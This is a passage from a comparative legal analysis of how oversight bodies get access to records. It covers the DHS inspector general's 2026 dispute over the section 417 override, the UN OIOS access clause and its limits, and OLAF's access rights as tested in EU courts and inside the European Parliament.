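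The CIA statute also covers refusals in which the Director does not invoke the override. Every six months the inspector general must certify that he has had "full and direct access to all information relevant" to his work. If he has tried everything and cannot get significant documents, he must tell the intelligence committees immediately. Other inspectors general first report the refusal to the agency head and wait 30 days before telling Congress.

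### How often agency heads have used it

Homeland Security secretaries have probably never used their section 417 power to block the inspector general. Cuffari told Congress in March 2026 that he had received no section 417 notice from any secretary or acting secretary in the nearly seven years since the Senate confirmed him, according to the letter from the DHS Office of Inspector General. A letter from Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator, claims that no secretary has used the power since the department was founded (Duckworth, 2026). Percival did not dispute this, and complained that earlier secretaries had "ignored this law". A timeline of the dispute by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), which runs to late June, lists no use either, although the project tracks immigration policy and could have missed a block on a classified audit.

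It is unclear how often the heads of the other agencies have blocked their inspectors general. Their statutes require notices to go to congressional committees but don't require anyone to publish or count them, and a CIA statement of reasons may be classified. A lack of public cases at these agencies is weak evidence that their heads have not used the power.

### The request for a list

In January 2026, federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis during protests over immigration enforcement. Duckworth met Cuffari on 29 January to ask why his office had not taken up her request, first made the previous autumn, to investigate every use of force in the deportation campaign.

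A week later Duckworth wrote to Noem that Percival had sent the inspector general's office at least one unprompted email reminding it, without an explicit threat, that section 417 existed. According to her letter, he had repeated the reminder in a more recent message and demanded a list of every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation. Duckworth called the section a "kill switch" and argued that any reasonable observer would take the reminders as a threat. She asked Noem to withdraw the demand, promise not to use the power, and ask Congress to repeal or narrow it.

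Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026) reports a department spokeswoman's reply that the secretary was entitled to use an existing law and that Congress could change it. Percival answered Duckworth the following Monday in a letter that the conservative outlet Blaze Media quotes at length in *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law* (2026). He confirmed that he had asked for the list and denied that Noem had tried to stop any investigation. He wrote that she needed the list to judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate. He also accused the inspector general of "illegal conduct", saying the office had for years kept this information from secretaries and so violated "an implied requirement of the statute".

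Percival is right that a secretary cannot stop a project she does not know about, and section 417 puts sensitive projects under her direction. But she can usually find out without a list of all projects. The department already gets notice of each audit, inspection and evaluation, and a request for sensitive files shows that a project needs them. The main gap is criminal investigations where the inspector general's office can get its evidence without asking, for example through a standing login. A list of all projects would cover far more than that, including projects she has no power to stop because they involve none of the six subjects.

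The text of section 417 does little to support Percival's implied requirement. Congress expressly required the CIA's inspector general to give the Director a list of projects every six months, with the title or subject of each, but put no such rule in section 417. Inferring from that omission that no list is required is an argument from silence, a kind the OLC found too weak in 2015, but Percival's argument also relies on silence.

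His request is also hard to reconcile with the notice rule. If the secretary can order the inspector general to hand over a list, the most obvious source of that power is her "authority, direction, and control" over sensitive projects. Section 417 requires written notice and reasons whenever she exercises that authority, as well as when she stops a project. Cuffari received no notice, so the department was in effect claiming the authority without meeting the condition Congress attached to it.

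### Is a notified override better than a quiet refusal?

The best argument for the override is that it makes the agency head give Congress reasons for a denial. The inspector general lost the login to the immigration enforcement database on 19 November 2025 without any secretary signing anything, and Congress heard about it on 2 March, from Cuffari alone. If Noem had used section 417, assuming the data fell within the six subjects, Congress would have had her reasons and Cuffari's response by 26 December. Light described the same problem at the Justice Department in 2015. When a department withholds files without using the override, the inspector general has to justify wanting them, without the Attorney General having to justify the denial.

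Light also thought withholding was unnecessary because agency heads have other remedies against an inspector general who leaks. They can ask the inspectors general's council to investigate, seek a prosecution, or ask the President to remove him. Cuffari's case shows how uncertain those remedies are. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other officials found that he had abused his authority in a separate matter and recommended action up to removal, but President Biden did not discipline him, according to Government Executive. Discipline also comes too late to protect an informant whose name has leaked, so an override for live undercover operations seems reasonable.

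The argument against the override is that it can deter investigations without being used. Reminding the inspector general's office of the power does not count as using it, so the reminder triggers no notice and Congress normally never hears of it. Staff may then choose safer subjects, and there is no file on the investigations they never opened.

Duckworth's evidence that this happened is thin. She pointed out that the office did not quickly open an inquiry into Pretti's death, although it regularly investigates shootings by Border Patrol agents. But the office had been turning down her wider request since October, and her letter doesn't give the date of the first reminder. On the day she wrote, the office announced that it was conducting eight reviews, including one of how the immigration police handle allegations of excessive force. In June it announced two more, on deaths and the use of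 force in immigration detention. These reviews don't rule out her claim, since a review of procedures is much less threatening to management than a criminal inquiry into particular agents. A partial government shutdown in the spring also makes the office's inaction harder to interpret, because it led the office to pause about 85% of its audits and reviews.

On balance, an override that requires notice is better than a quiet refusal, but only if it is the sole way to refuse. Cuffari reads the Act as making it the sole way, except under laws that name him and limit his access. But the Act doesn't penalize a department that skips the notice, so a manager who wants to withhold a file has an incentive to delay or set conditions instead of getting the secretary to sign an override. The absence of any notice in two decades may mean that secretaries were restrained, or that they found easier ways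 to withhold files.

The notice could be more useful if it also covered times when management mentions the power to the inspector general or uses it to ask for a list, which is how the department used it in 2026. Section 417 requires no record of either. The power could also be narrower. The Energy Secretary can keep an inspector general away from nuclear secrets but has no power to stop the rest of the audit, whereas the Homeland Security secretary can end a whole project over one sensitive file.

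The secretary's power to block investigations under section 417 also covers investigations of herself and her staff. The CIA Director can stop an inquiry into himself too, but his inspector general must tell the intelligence committees immediately when an inquiry should focus on the agency's most senior officials. Congress would therefore already know about the inquiry when he stopped it. At Homeland Security, the committees might first learn of such an investigation from the notice that ended it.

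## How has the UN clause fared when managers resisted?

The Secretary-General wrote the UN access clause himself, so a later Secretary-General could rewrite it. A US agency head, by contrast, can lawfully block an inspector general only in the ways Congress has allowed. Managers who resisted OIOS don't seem to have needed the clause changed. Most of the recorded disputes were about whether the office's mandate covered a particular body or who would pay for an audit.

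### Who wrote the right of access

A note at the end of the 1994 bulletin lists the paragraphs that come from General Assembly resolution 48/218 B. The Secretary-General added the rest, including the access clause in paragraph 4.

| Rule in the 1994 bulletin | Paragraph | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The office may start and carry out any action it considers necessary | 2 | General Assembly |
| Nobody may prohibit an action within its mandate | 3 | Secretary-General |
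| Access to people, records and premises; power to demand compliance | 4 | Secretary-General |
| The office also covers separately administered organs | 1 and 6 | Secretary-General |
| One five-year term for its head; removal only with the Assembly's approval | 8 and 9 | General Assembly |
| Annual report to the Assembly | 27 | General Assembly |
| Summary of refusals in that report | 28(g) | Secretary-General |

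The Assembly's text does little to secure the office's access to records. The draft resolution of July 1994, which the United Nations set out in its budget statement, uses the word "access" only once, in asking the Secretary-General to let staff go to the office in confidence. An auditor can argue that the authority to carry out "any action" implies a right to see records, because an audit is impossible without them, but this leaves open how soon managers must hand them over and whether the right covers confidential files.

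On 1 September 1993, Boutros Boutros-Ghali merged four units, which dealt with audit, evaluation, monitoring and management advice, into a new inspections office that could begin any audit or investigation "without any hindrance or need for prior clearance". He reused those words in paragraph 4 a year later. Until the merger, staff in three of the four units could not insist on seeing confidential memoranda that they thought relevant, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of Inspections and Investigations, 1993-1994* (1994).

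Mohamed Aly Niazi, who ran the merged office, reported that this power made a significant difference to the speed and results of the work. He was judging his own office, and some of the difference may have come from the merger, which brought the office closer to the Secretary-General. The monitoring and evaluation units had previously reported to the Secretary-General through three layers of officials who had other duties. Still, Niazi's report is useful evidence that UN managers withheld papers from reviewers who had no right to demand them.

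A later Secretary-General could narrow the right by issuing a new bulletin, which is how Boutros-Ghali created it. His 1994 bulletin replaced two of his own, neither more than about a year old, and he did not need the Assembly's vote for the wording he added. A new bulletin could not contradict the resolution, for example by giving OIOS's head a renewable term, but it could exclude legal advice or medical files from paragraph 4 and delete the duty to report refusals. The Assembly might then learn of the change only if a government or the head of OIOS raised it.

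The same flexibility could also help the office, because a Secretary-General could add a notwithstanding clause without waiting for member states to agree on the wording. Congress took more than a year after the OLC's 2015 opinion to pass a permanent one.

The Assembly could remove the risk by putting the access clause into a resolution. It has reviewed the office's work six times since 1999, but its most recent resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) leaves access out. Apart from a paragraph on the head's single term, that resolution only schedules the next review for the Assembly's 84th session, which opens in 2029.

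Managers may also have trouble finding the rule. The oversight page on the UN's online policy portal, *Oversight Functions*, lists a financial regulation and the 2002 bulletin on how OIOS is organised, but not the 1994 bulletin. The omission does not repeal the 1994 bulletin, but a manager in a field office who looks up his duties there will not find paragraph 4.

### What happens after a refusal

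The head of OIOS can demand compliance from "programme managers", the officials who run UN activities. This power does not obviously extend to the boards of government delegates that oversee UN bodies.

The United Nations attached no penalty to ignoring the access requirement. The same bulletin does make it misconduct to leak a confidential report made to OIOS or to knowingly make a false one, and it requires disciplinary proceedings against anyone who retaliates against a colleague for cooperating. The Secretary-General decides whether to discipline a manager who withholds a file.

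Twenty days after the date of the bulletin, Niazi wrote to Boutros-Ghali that no system of accountability would work without prompt sanctions. He recommended specific penalties for managers who disregard UN rules.

The Assembly learns of refusals through the annual report, which summarizes them. The Secretary-General must forward the report unchanged, though he may add his own comments.

The annual report is a slow way to complain about a refusal. The reporting year ends on 30 June, and OIOS's website dates the 2024–25 report to 11 August 2025. If a manager had refused a request in July 2024, the Assembly could have waited 13 months to read about it, whereas an American inspector general goes to Congress after 30 days.

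Since December 2004, an Assembly resolution has also given every member state the right to request any OIOS report, and by 2007 the office was listing the titles on its website each month. Any government can therefore learn that a manager withheld a file if an auditor noted it in an ordinary audit report and the government requests that report. The head of OIOS may edit a report to protect confidentiality or the rights of people under investigation, and may withhold one in extraordinary circumstances.

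### Why refusals are hard to count

Refusals are hard to count from the annual reports, as OIOS's *Report on the activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2007) shows. In the year to June 2007 the office issued 268 reports with 1,792 recommendations. An annex lists the items that paragraph 28 of the bulletin requires and where each one appears. The entry is "none" for recommendations that the Secretary-General rejected and for earlier decisions that management revised.

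The entry for refusals is much less clear. OIOS combined refusals with recommendations on which it could not agree with management, and referred readers to paragraphs 27 and 28 and an addendum. Neither paragraph describes a refusal, since paragraph 27 is about the evaluation division's plans and paragraph 28 is about a review of OIOS's executive office. The addendum deals with recommendations.

The most likely explanation is a numbering mistake. Other cross-references in the annex are two or three paragraphs too low, so OIOS probably meant paragraphs 29 and 30, under the heading "Impediments to work", which are about UN bodies that would not pay for audits. If that is right, OIOS treated a refusal of money as a refusal of "assistance", which is a fair reading of paragraph 28(g). But readers still cannot tell from the annex whether any manager withheld a document that year.

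The same report does describe one case in which several UN bodies refused to share documents after the Indian Ocean tsunami. OIOS put it in a section on transparency, and the annex does not mention it.

A full count would also have to cover several series of reports. The 2007 report left out peacekeeping and a special team that was investigating procurement, both of which OIOS reported on separately. OIOS (2021) and *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) also exclude peace operations, which have their own report for each calendar year. Trouble over access seems most likely in peacekeeping missions, because they handle large contracts far from headquarters. OIOS (2008) also explained that it could include only selected findings because of limits on the length of Assembly documents.

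The lack of reported refusals is therefore weak evidence that managers hand everything over. It is slightly stronger evidence that they seldom refuse openly, because the head of OIOS has a secure term and little reason to hide a serious dispute from the Assembly.

The findings of investigations point the same way. In 2006–07, OIOS investigators found that senior officials at the UN's Nairobi office often misused official vehicles, causing unnecessary overtime for drivers and bodyguards. They also found that a country representative of the UN drugs office was living rent-free in a government house that he had not disclosed. The officials probably didn't volunteer any of this. But only investigations that obtained enough evidence produce such findings, so the findings don't show how many others stalled.

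The Nairobi cases suggest another reason why managers might not refuse access. Managers who can ignore the result of an investigation have less reason to obstruct it and risk an entry in OIOS's annual report. OIOS recommended action against senior managers in the Nairobi security service, but management had not responded by the time OIOS wrote its annual report. The Secretary-General's executive office had not responded to a separate recommendation on the misuse of vehicles either.

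Paragraph 4 remains largely untested within the Secretariat by the standard used for the American wordings. The documented resistance came from bodies that the Secretary-General controls less closely.

### Bodies with rules of their own

Some parts of the UN, such as its development programme (UNDP), have their own governing boards and administrative rules. Paragraph 1 of the bulletin includes these "separately administered organs" in OIOS's responsibilities. Paragraph 6 requires OIOS to take their rules into account and to develop ways of improving their internal oversight.

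"Take into account" is weaker than "comply with". If a fund's rules make its audit reports confidential, OIOS must consider those rules but can still insist on seeing the reports, because paragraph 4 lists no exceptions.

Managers of the funds and programmes have a better argument about the text's authority. The Secretary-General added both paragraphs, while the Assembly left the matter open. Its July 1994 draft asked him to consult the boards of the funds and programmes and then recommend how the resolution should apply to their oversight. Five years later, the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolution 48/218 B* (2000) postponed the question of oversight in the funds and programmes. A fund could argue that the member states had never decided that OIOS could demand its files, and that its own board's rules should prevail until they did.

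The Assembly had asked OIOS for a single report combining different UN bodies' audits and investigations of the tsunami relief work. Each body's auditors could see only its own accounts, so if two agencies had paid the same supplier for the same shipment, the double payment would probably come to light only when someone compared both sets of audits. In 2006 OIOS told the Assembly that it could not fully carry out the request because the bodies had not agreed to share their internal audit reports with it.

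OIOS did not name the bodies involved in its annual report. If some were specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization, which are separate organisations with their own member states, paragraph 4 gave OIOS no right to their files. For a fund or programme inside the UN, the words "all records, documents or other materials" plainly cover an audit report, but OIOS does not seem to have relied on them, and described the obstacle as a "lack of agreement". For bodies inside the UN, the clause either failed or OIOS judged it too weak to be worth using, which suggests that it had little force beyond the Secretariat.

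OIOS fared no better when the whole Assembly, which outranks the Secretary-General, asked it for a report. There is no sign that the Assembly also ordered the other bodies to supply what the report needed.

The UN responded by negotiating. A committee of senior managers from across the UN system began to discuss whether its organisations should share audit reports, and OIOS became chair of a working group tasked with agreeing on how to audit joint offices and multi-donor funds. Such agreements can cover separate organisations that no bulletin binds, but the bodies to be audited must consent.

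OIOS can also lack jurisdiction over some of the people involved in a case. OIOS investigated a staff member in Geneva over the purchase and use of a car with diplomatic plates and a duty-free petrol card. The seller was a senior official of an expert body that belongs to the General Assembly. OIOS had no authority over that body, so it could pursue only the buyer. It gave its report to the President of the Assembly, who replied that the seller's conduct would be investigated.

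The UN has also needed legal advice on the limits of the office's mandate. A collection of UN legal opinions includes a note to the head of OIOS about the office's authority over the UN Staff Union, which represents employees. Paragraph 3 protects only actions within the mandate, so a body that persuades the UN's lawyers that it is outside the mandate does not have to argue about particular documents.

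### The Compensation Commission stops paying

The Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission in 1991 to pay people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Its Governing Council had the same member states as the Security Council. By June 2007 the Commission had awarded about $52.4 billion and paid out just over $22.1 billion of it.

OIOS's auditors did gain access to the claims process. A list of OIOS reports for July 2003 to June 2005 includes audits of three batches of claims and an advisory opinion on its review of selected claims. In December 2004 the Assembly called for internal oversight of the "entire claims process", which suggests that coverage had been partial until then. The request alone does not show whether the Commission, a shortage of auditors or OIOS's own priorities had limited coverage.

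Outsiders had little chance of learning at the time whether managers had obstructed an audit. The Independent Inquiry Committee, which examined the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq, counted 55 internal audits and three summary reports on the programme and related work, including the Commission's. The UN had not published any of them before it agreed to let the inquiry release them, so until then only officials could read them.

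The UN's external auditors recommended that the Commission consider setting up an audit committee. The Commission replied that it already had an oversight mechanism, the Governing Council, and that the Council was not inclined to create a formal committee (United Nations, 2005). The Council had set up only an informal group to oversee checks for duplicate awards in two categories of claim. The external auditors noted that this group had a limited scope and planned to return to the matter.

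The Governing Council also controlled the money for OIOS's audits. Until the end of 2006 the Commission paid for two auditors. For 2007 OIOS asked for two again, to cover everything it rated as high or moderate risk. In October 2006 the head of OIOS, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, met the Commission's executive secretary, and they agreed that he would recommend one. The Council approved only $100,000, enough for one auditor for six months. It expected the Commission's secretariat to shrink to a small remnant by the middle of the year. In June 2007 a committee of the Council declined to provide more money, so nobody from OIOS would examine the Commission in the second half of the year, although more than $30 billion in awards was still unpaid.

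The Council's case had some basis, since the Commission had finished processing claims in June 2005 and two auditors are a lot for a small office that mainly transfers money. But the audits were still finding problems. The Commission had identified about $70.6 million in overpayments by June 2006, and OIOS concluded that the Commission had used inadequate data to look for them. For example, it had not systematically checked individual claims against a Kuwaiti database of residents' identification numbers. The extra searches that OIOS recommended found another $2.42 million in overpayments, about 24 times what the Council approved for auditing in 2007.

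Paragraph 4 could not solve this problem. The auditors' criticism of the Commission's data suggests they could see much of it, and OIOS did not report that anyone had refused them a file. The power to demand compliance applies to programme managers, who did not set the audit budget, and the Secretary-General had no authority over the member states on the Council. OIOS could only record its objection and state that the Council now bore the risk.

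The Commission was an extreme case of a general arrangement in which UN bodies that relied on voluntary contributions or other outside money paid for their own internal audits. This followed from the bulletin, which requires the Secretary-General to give OIOS its own section in the UN's regular budget but also expects other funds to pay for some of the office's work. According to OIOS, in 2007 the UN Environment Programme paid for only one mid-level auditor to cover both its own budget of about $300 million and environmental treaty bodies with about $600 million. The UN University would pay only for travel, so OIOS could not audit it that year. OIOS also cancelled an audit at the UN's trade and development body because of a problem with funding the auditor's post.

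The UN General Assembly (2004) had asked the Secretary-General how to guarantee OIOS's "full operational independence", taking into account the views of external oversight bodies. In 2007 OIOS still listed independent funding as a very significant unresolved issue from reviews of its audit work.

OIOS was reporting on the Commission again by the time of the annual report for 2009–10. A United Nations press summary of that report mentions a section on oversight of the Commission.

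## How has OLAF's clause fared in court and inside the EU institutions?

The UN bodies that resisted OIOS often argued that its mandate did not cover them, and no court settled the point. Two EU banks made much the same argument against OLAF, but the EU has a court for such disputes, and it ruled against both banks in 2003.

OLAF was then working under its first regulation, of May 1999, which gave it "immediate and unannounced access to any information" that EU institutions and bodies held, and to their premises. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1073/1999* (1999) justifies this wording on the grounds that internal investigations "can be conducted only if the Office is guaranteed access" to all premises, information and documents.

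### Two banks keep fraud inquiries in-house

In October 1999 the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro area, made its own audit directorate responsible for investigating fraud inside the bank. A committee of three outsiders appointed by the bank's Governing Council would monitor the auditors. Staff had to report suspected fraud to the auditors or the committee, and the ECB's decision did not mention OLAF's powers, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003).

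The EIB never published its decision, but the judgment in its case, available on the legal database BAILII, describes the arrangement. To get information, OLAF's Director had to write to the bank's President, set out the circumstances of the investigation and explain why he needed the material. The President could then release particular documents, tell the bank's head of audit to investigate and report, or grant access "subject to necessary conditions and/or other safeguards to be defined".

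Even this applied only to operations that the bank ran with money from the EU budget or the European Development Fund. The bank estimated that managing EU revenue and spending made up about 10% of its business. It would investigate its other operations itself and ask for OLAF's help when it wanted it.

Like the scoping memo that Kristi Noem asked an American inspector general for in 2026, this arrangement made access depend on an explanation that management could find insufficient. The difference is that the Commission, of which OLAF is part, could take the banks to court. It sued the ECB in January 2000, with the support of the Parliament, the Council and the Netherlands.

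### Why "all" worked this time

Both banks argued that the regulation did not apply to them because they had their own money. The treaty article behind the regulation protected "the financial interests of the Community", which the ECB took to mean the EU's budget. The ECB received nothing from that budget. Its capital came from the national central banks, which would also cover any losses beyond its reserves.

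The Court of Justice rejected this reading. The regulation covered bodies "established by, or on the basis of, the Treaties", and a treaty had established each bank. The preamble also called for investigations in "all" such bodies, and the text did not treat bodies with separate funds differently. Neighbouring articles of the treaty use "budget", so "financial interests" presumably means something wider.

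The word "all" was well suited to the question here, which was whether the banks belonged to the group that the regulation described. It had not helped the American inspectors general, because their dispute was about which of two laws an official should obey. The result is somewhat reassuring for a drafter who wants to cover subsidiaries or separately funded units.

### Independence and secret files

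The ECB's more serious argument was about its independence. The treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions. The ECB said that an investigation, or even the threat of one, could put pressure on the people who set interest rates. It conceded that the likelihood of this was "extremely small", but argued that financial markets might lose confidence if OLAF merely appeared to give the Commission influence over the bank. The EIB made a similar point about its investors.

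This argument had some force in 1999, because OLAF depended on the Commission for its budget and its staff depended on the Commission for promotion.

The Court answered that the treaty protects the ECB's independence so that it can do its job. That independence does not place the bank outside EU law, and the Commission and the Court itself have comparable guarantees. The regulation also protected OLAF from the Commission by barring OLAF's Director from taking instructions. Neither bank had shown how a fraud inquiry would stop it from setting interest rates or making loans.

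The Court was not persuaded by the banks' own anti-fraud systems either. The legislature was entitled to prefer one specialised investigator over separate systems designed by each body. The ECB also argued that OLAF would be ineffective because it could not follow a case into the national central banks, but the Court found that this did not make an investigation inside the ECB pointless.

Confidentiality was a harder question, because the ECB does hold information that could move markets or help forgers. It cited its interest-rate decisions, its plans to influence exchange rates and the technical details of banknotes. It said that protecting these would require excluding all its basic tasks from OLAF's investigations, which would leave OLAF with almost nothing to do.

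The Court accepted that some of this information must stay confidential. But OLAF's staff were under a duty of professional secrecy, and the sensitive material could not plausibly make up most of the ECB's documents. The ECB could restrict access to particular matters in its implementing decision, but it would have to show that the restrictions were necessary.

That last condition is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone drafting an access clause, because it lets management protect a real secret but keeps the burden of proof on management. In 2010, by contrast, the FBI's lawyers could withhold files while the inspector general had to argue for their release.

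### What the banks got out of losing

The Court annulled both decisions on 10 July 2003. In the EIB's case, it objected that access depended, "in each individual case, on the authorisation of the President" of the bank. The regulation required OLAF to inform an institution when OLAF asked it for information, and the Court found that it did not allow a further requirement of approval.

The Court narrowed OLAF's right in one respect, however. The EIB had complained that OLAF's Director could open an investigation without giving reasons, and the 1999 text said only that he decided whether to open one, on his own initiative or at an institution's request. The Court read the text in light of its purpose and safeguards, and concluded that he needed "sufficiently serious suspicions" of fraud, corruption or other illegal activity. *Press Release No 59/03* (European Court of Justice, 2003) presented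 this as one of the limits that made OLAF's powers acceptable. The regulation itself now sets a similar threshold.

Three weeks later the ECB accepted the ruling, gave up its separate system and promised to adapt its rules. In *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), it also quoted, with evident approval, the ruling's sentences on matters specific to its work and on confidential information. This signalled that the bank would use the room the ruling left it.

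OLAF's clause held up by the test applied to the other clauses, since the Court enforced it without any change to the text. The victory took three and a half years. The Commission had challenged the banks' rules in general rather than a refusal of one particular file, so the judgments settle who has the right but don't show how quickly a bank hands over a document when investigators ask.

### Rules that each institution writes for itself

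The implementing decision remained the weak point. The 1999 regulation gave OLAF its right of access "provided that" it complied with certain rules, including any procedures the institution itself had adopted, so the body under investigation set some of the conditions for its own investigation.

The legislature knew this was risky. On the day it adopted the regulation, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed an agreement with a model decision attached. They promised to depart from the model only where their own requirements made this "a technical necessity". They only invited other bodies to join, and the banks' 1999 decisions show what an institution might write if it ignored the model.

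The ECB argued that it did not have to adopt a decision, and that the regulation set no deadline for one anyway. The Court held that the decision was compulsory, but said the missing deadline made no difference to the case. An institution that refused outright, as the ECB had, would therefore lose in court, but one that kept promising to finish its draft decision might be harder to sue.

Letting institutions write these rules is defensible, because a parliament, a court and a central bank keep different kinds of secrets, and a regulation that tried to list them all would probably be worse. But a general power to set conditions invites disputes about which conditions are acceptable. The European Parliament had such a dispute with its own members almost immediately.

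### Seventy-one members go to court

The Parliament adopted its implementing decision in November 1999, following the model with some changes. The decision required members to "cooperate fully" with OLAF and to report evidence of fraud to the Parliament's President or directly to OLAF. The Parliament's security office had to help with an investigation if OLAF's Director asked. But the rules on members' immunity and their right to refuse to testify would "remain unchanged", and the decision did not specify whether immunity extended to a member's office.

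Willi Rothley, a German Socialist, and 70 other members sued the Parliament in January 2000, arguing that the decision threatened their independence and immunity.

On 2 May 2000 the President of the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, suspended the 71 members' duties to cooperate and report until the court could decide the case. He also ordered the Parliament to let OLAF into their offices only with their consent, and to warn them of any imminent step that concerned them. According to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 32/00* (2000), he thought it possible that the protocol on immunities protected members against OLAF, because OLAF's work might lead to a prosecution. He was also troubled that investigators could go through an office while the member was away, and that the Parliament's decision included no specific safeguard against this.

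Harding (2000), writing in the newspaper European Voice, called the case a landmark, though the order protected only the 71 members who had sued. For almost 22 months, OLAF could enter one of their offices only with that member's consent.

The order ended in February 2002, when the court dismissed the case without deciding whether immunity covered the offices. A private person could challenge an EU measure of this kind only if it concerned that person individually. The Parliament's decision applied equally to every present and future member (European Court of Justice, *Press Release No 17/02*, 2002), so none of them could challenge it directly.

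The members appealed and lost on 30 March 2004. The appeal was only about whether they could sue, so OLAF did not win the right to search, although EUobserver's headline, *MEPs lose appeal over office searches*, suggests it did.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court) of 30 March 2004* (2004) described how the question might return to court. A member of the Parliament who believed that EU law allowed him to refuse cooperation could refuse, and if the Parliament then took measures against him, he could challenge them. He could also challenge any act by OLAF that infringed his immunity. The Court accepted that its review would come after the event.

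This is a reasonable way to run a court system, but it lets whoever controls access decide first whether investigators get in. A member can complain after investigators enter, whereas if they are kept out, the evidence may be gone before any judge considers the matter.

### March 2011: the Parliament refuses

The question came up again, and this time the Parliament's own authorities refused. In March 2011 the Sunday Times reported that members of the Parliament had agreed to propose changes to consumer protection law in return for €100,000 each, promised by journalists posing as lobbyists. According to an article on the Kyiv Post website, two members resigned and a third lost his place in his party, though everyone the Sunday Times named denied wrongdoing.

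OLAF's investigators went to the Parliament's Brussels premises on 22 March, two days after the first report. They told the authorities there that they intended to inspect the members' offices immediately. According to OLAF, the authorities refused to let them in.

Jerzy Buzek, the Parliament's President, at first denied that OLAF could investigate at all. He argued that its mandate covered only abuses related to the EU budget, as EUobserver's *Meer tumult rondom weigering onderzoek antifraudebureau naar corruptie Europees Parlement* reported in the standoff's second week. Agence Europe's *Divergences on Olaf's powers of investigation at EP* (2011) reported that the Parliament's legal staff also opposed investigations in the offices. The Green group backed OLAF.

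Buzek had a fair argument that the affair fell outside OLAF's mandate. Under Article 1 of the 1999 regulation, OLAF fought fraud and corruption that affected the EU's financial interests, and it investigated professional misconduct "to that end". The bribes came from a newspaper, and no EU money was missing. But the preamble described OLAF's responsibility as reaching "beyond the protection of financial interests" to irregular conduct more generally.

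Buzek gave up the argument on 30 March and accepted that OLAF could conduct an administrative investigation in this case. The Parliament's lawyers had analysed the request and senior officials of the two institutions had discussed it, according to the Parlementaire Monitor's *Voorzitter Europees Parlement wil onderzoek Europees anti-fraudebureau met beperkingen toestaan* (2011).

The Parliament still refused OLAF access to the offices because this was not a criminal investigation, according to Agence Europe's *EP refuses OLAF access to MEPs' offices* (2011). Willis, in *Buzek allows Olaf probe, continues to deny access to offices*, reported that the Parliament's secretary general had delivered Buzek's letter in person.

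That reason is weak given the regulation's text, which gave OLAF access to premises for administrative investigations, the only kind it conducts. If only criminal investigators could enter an office, OLAF's right of entry would never apply to offices.

Buzek could have made a better argument. The regulation made internal investigations subject to the protocol on immunities, and a judge had already found that the protocol might protect members against OLAF. No court had since decided whether it did, because the Rothley case ended without a ruling on that point.

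On the record up to 31 March 2011, the clause failed. It provided for "immediate and unannounced" access, and the investigators had met its requirements, but they did not get in. There is no sign that anyone took the refusal to court. The Commission had been willing to sue two banks, but it may have been less willing to sue the Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission.

### Both rules stay in the regulation

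The Parliament was already helping to write a new regulation for OLAF. In October 2012 it agreed that OLAF should have "immediate and unannounced access" to the premises of EU institutions. The same text kept the statute for members in force, and EUobserver's *MEPs to limit anti-fraud investigations* linked that statute to immunity from detention and legal proceedings, an immunity that only the Parliament can lift.

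A fuller copy of the same article, Parlementaire Monitor's *Europarlementariërs scherp op antifraudeonderzoeken*, reports that the Parliament would also be told in advance of any attempt to enter a member's office. Inge Graessle, the German member who negotiated for the Parliament, said that OLAF could not intrude on members' rights "on the basis of rumours". Her concern was legitimate, since a government could try to use a fraud allegation against an opponent. But advance notice makes an unannounced visit difficult, unless the officials who are notified keep the visit secret from the member.

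The regulation now in force does not require OLAF to give its notice in advance. It keeps OLAF's right of access and the two sources of members' immunity, the protocol and the statute. It does not state whether an OLAF inspection breaches that immunity, the point in dispute in 2000 and again in 2011.

The Parliament had another opportunity in April 2019, when it voted on its position on an amendment. Agence Europe's *European Parliament supports OLAF investigating MEPs' offices to protect EU's financial interests* reported that a majority defeated an attempt by three political groups to postpone the vote.

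The final amendment of December 2020 did not settle the question. It added a definition that expressly counts members of the Parliament and of the ECB's Governing Council as members of an institution, so OLAF's rules on members clearly cover them. But the regulation still lists the two sources of immunity among the laws it does not affect. A member who wants to keep OLAF out of an office therefore has much the same argument as in 2011.

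### Copying a company's files

OLAF's position at companies is different, because it can call on national authorities if someone refuses it access. For years it was less clear whether OLAF also had to follow national procedure when access was not refused.

In *Sigma Orionis v Commission* (2018), a French company that had received EU research grants argued that OLAF had collected evidence at its premises without respecting French law. The General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) held that EU law governs such an inspection. OLAF needs a national judge's authorisation only if the company objects and national law requires it.

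*Vialto Consulting v Commission* (2019) was about digital data. In 2016, OLAF inspected a Hungarian consultancy over an EU-funded project in Turkey and wanted forensic copies of its files to index and search by keyword. The company withheld part of the data and later lost an EU-funded contract, so it sued for damages, arguing that OLAF had asked for material unrelated to the project. The General Court sided with OLAF on this point, because investigators cannot know which files are relevant until they collect and search them.

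The reasoning matters beyond companies, because any right to "relevant" data raises the question of who sorts the relevant files from the rest. If the company does it, OLAF gets only an extract, but if OLAF does it, its investigators will hold some irrelevant files. The General Court allowed OLAF to do the sorting, so the protection that a narrow request would have given has to come from safeguards on searching and storing the copy.

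The 2020 amendment wrote much of the first ruling into the regulation. If a company submits to an inspection, OLAF no longer has to accept the access limits that apply to national inspectors. The amendment defines resistance broadly, as refusing access to premises, concealing information or preventing any activity the inspection requires. If a company resists, national authorities must help OLAF, following their own procedural rules.

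A company can therefore make national law apply again by objecting, although the police may then visit it. A company that cooperates still has the right not to incriminate itself and to have a person of its choice present, but waiting for that person must not unduly delay the start of the inspection.

National law also governs access to company employees' private phones and computers. The EU regulation lets OLAF inspect a private device used for work only under the conditions that apply to national inspectors in that country. An investigator may therefore be able to search a phone in one member state but not in another. This makes OLAF's access hard to predict in cross-border fraud cases, where a European investigator is most needed.

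### The clause since 2020

The Commission proposed the amendment in 2018, after a 2017 evaluation found that OLAF's powers varied too much between countries because they depended on national law. The EU was also about to open the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can bring criminal cases over EU money, and OLAF's rules had to fit alongside it.

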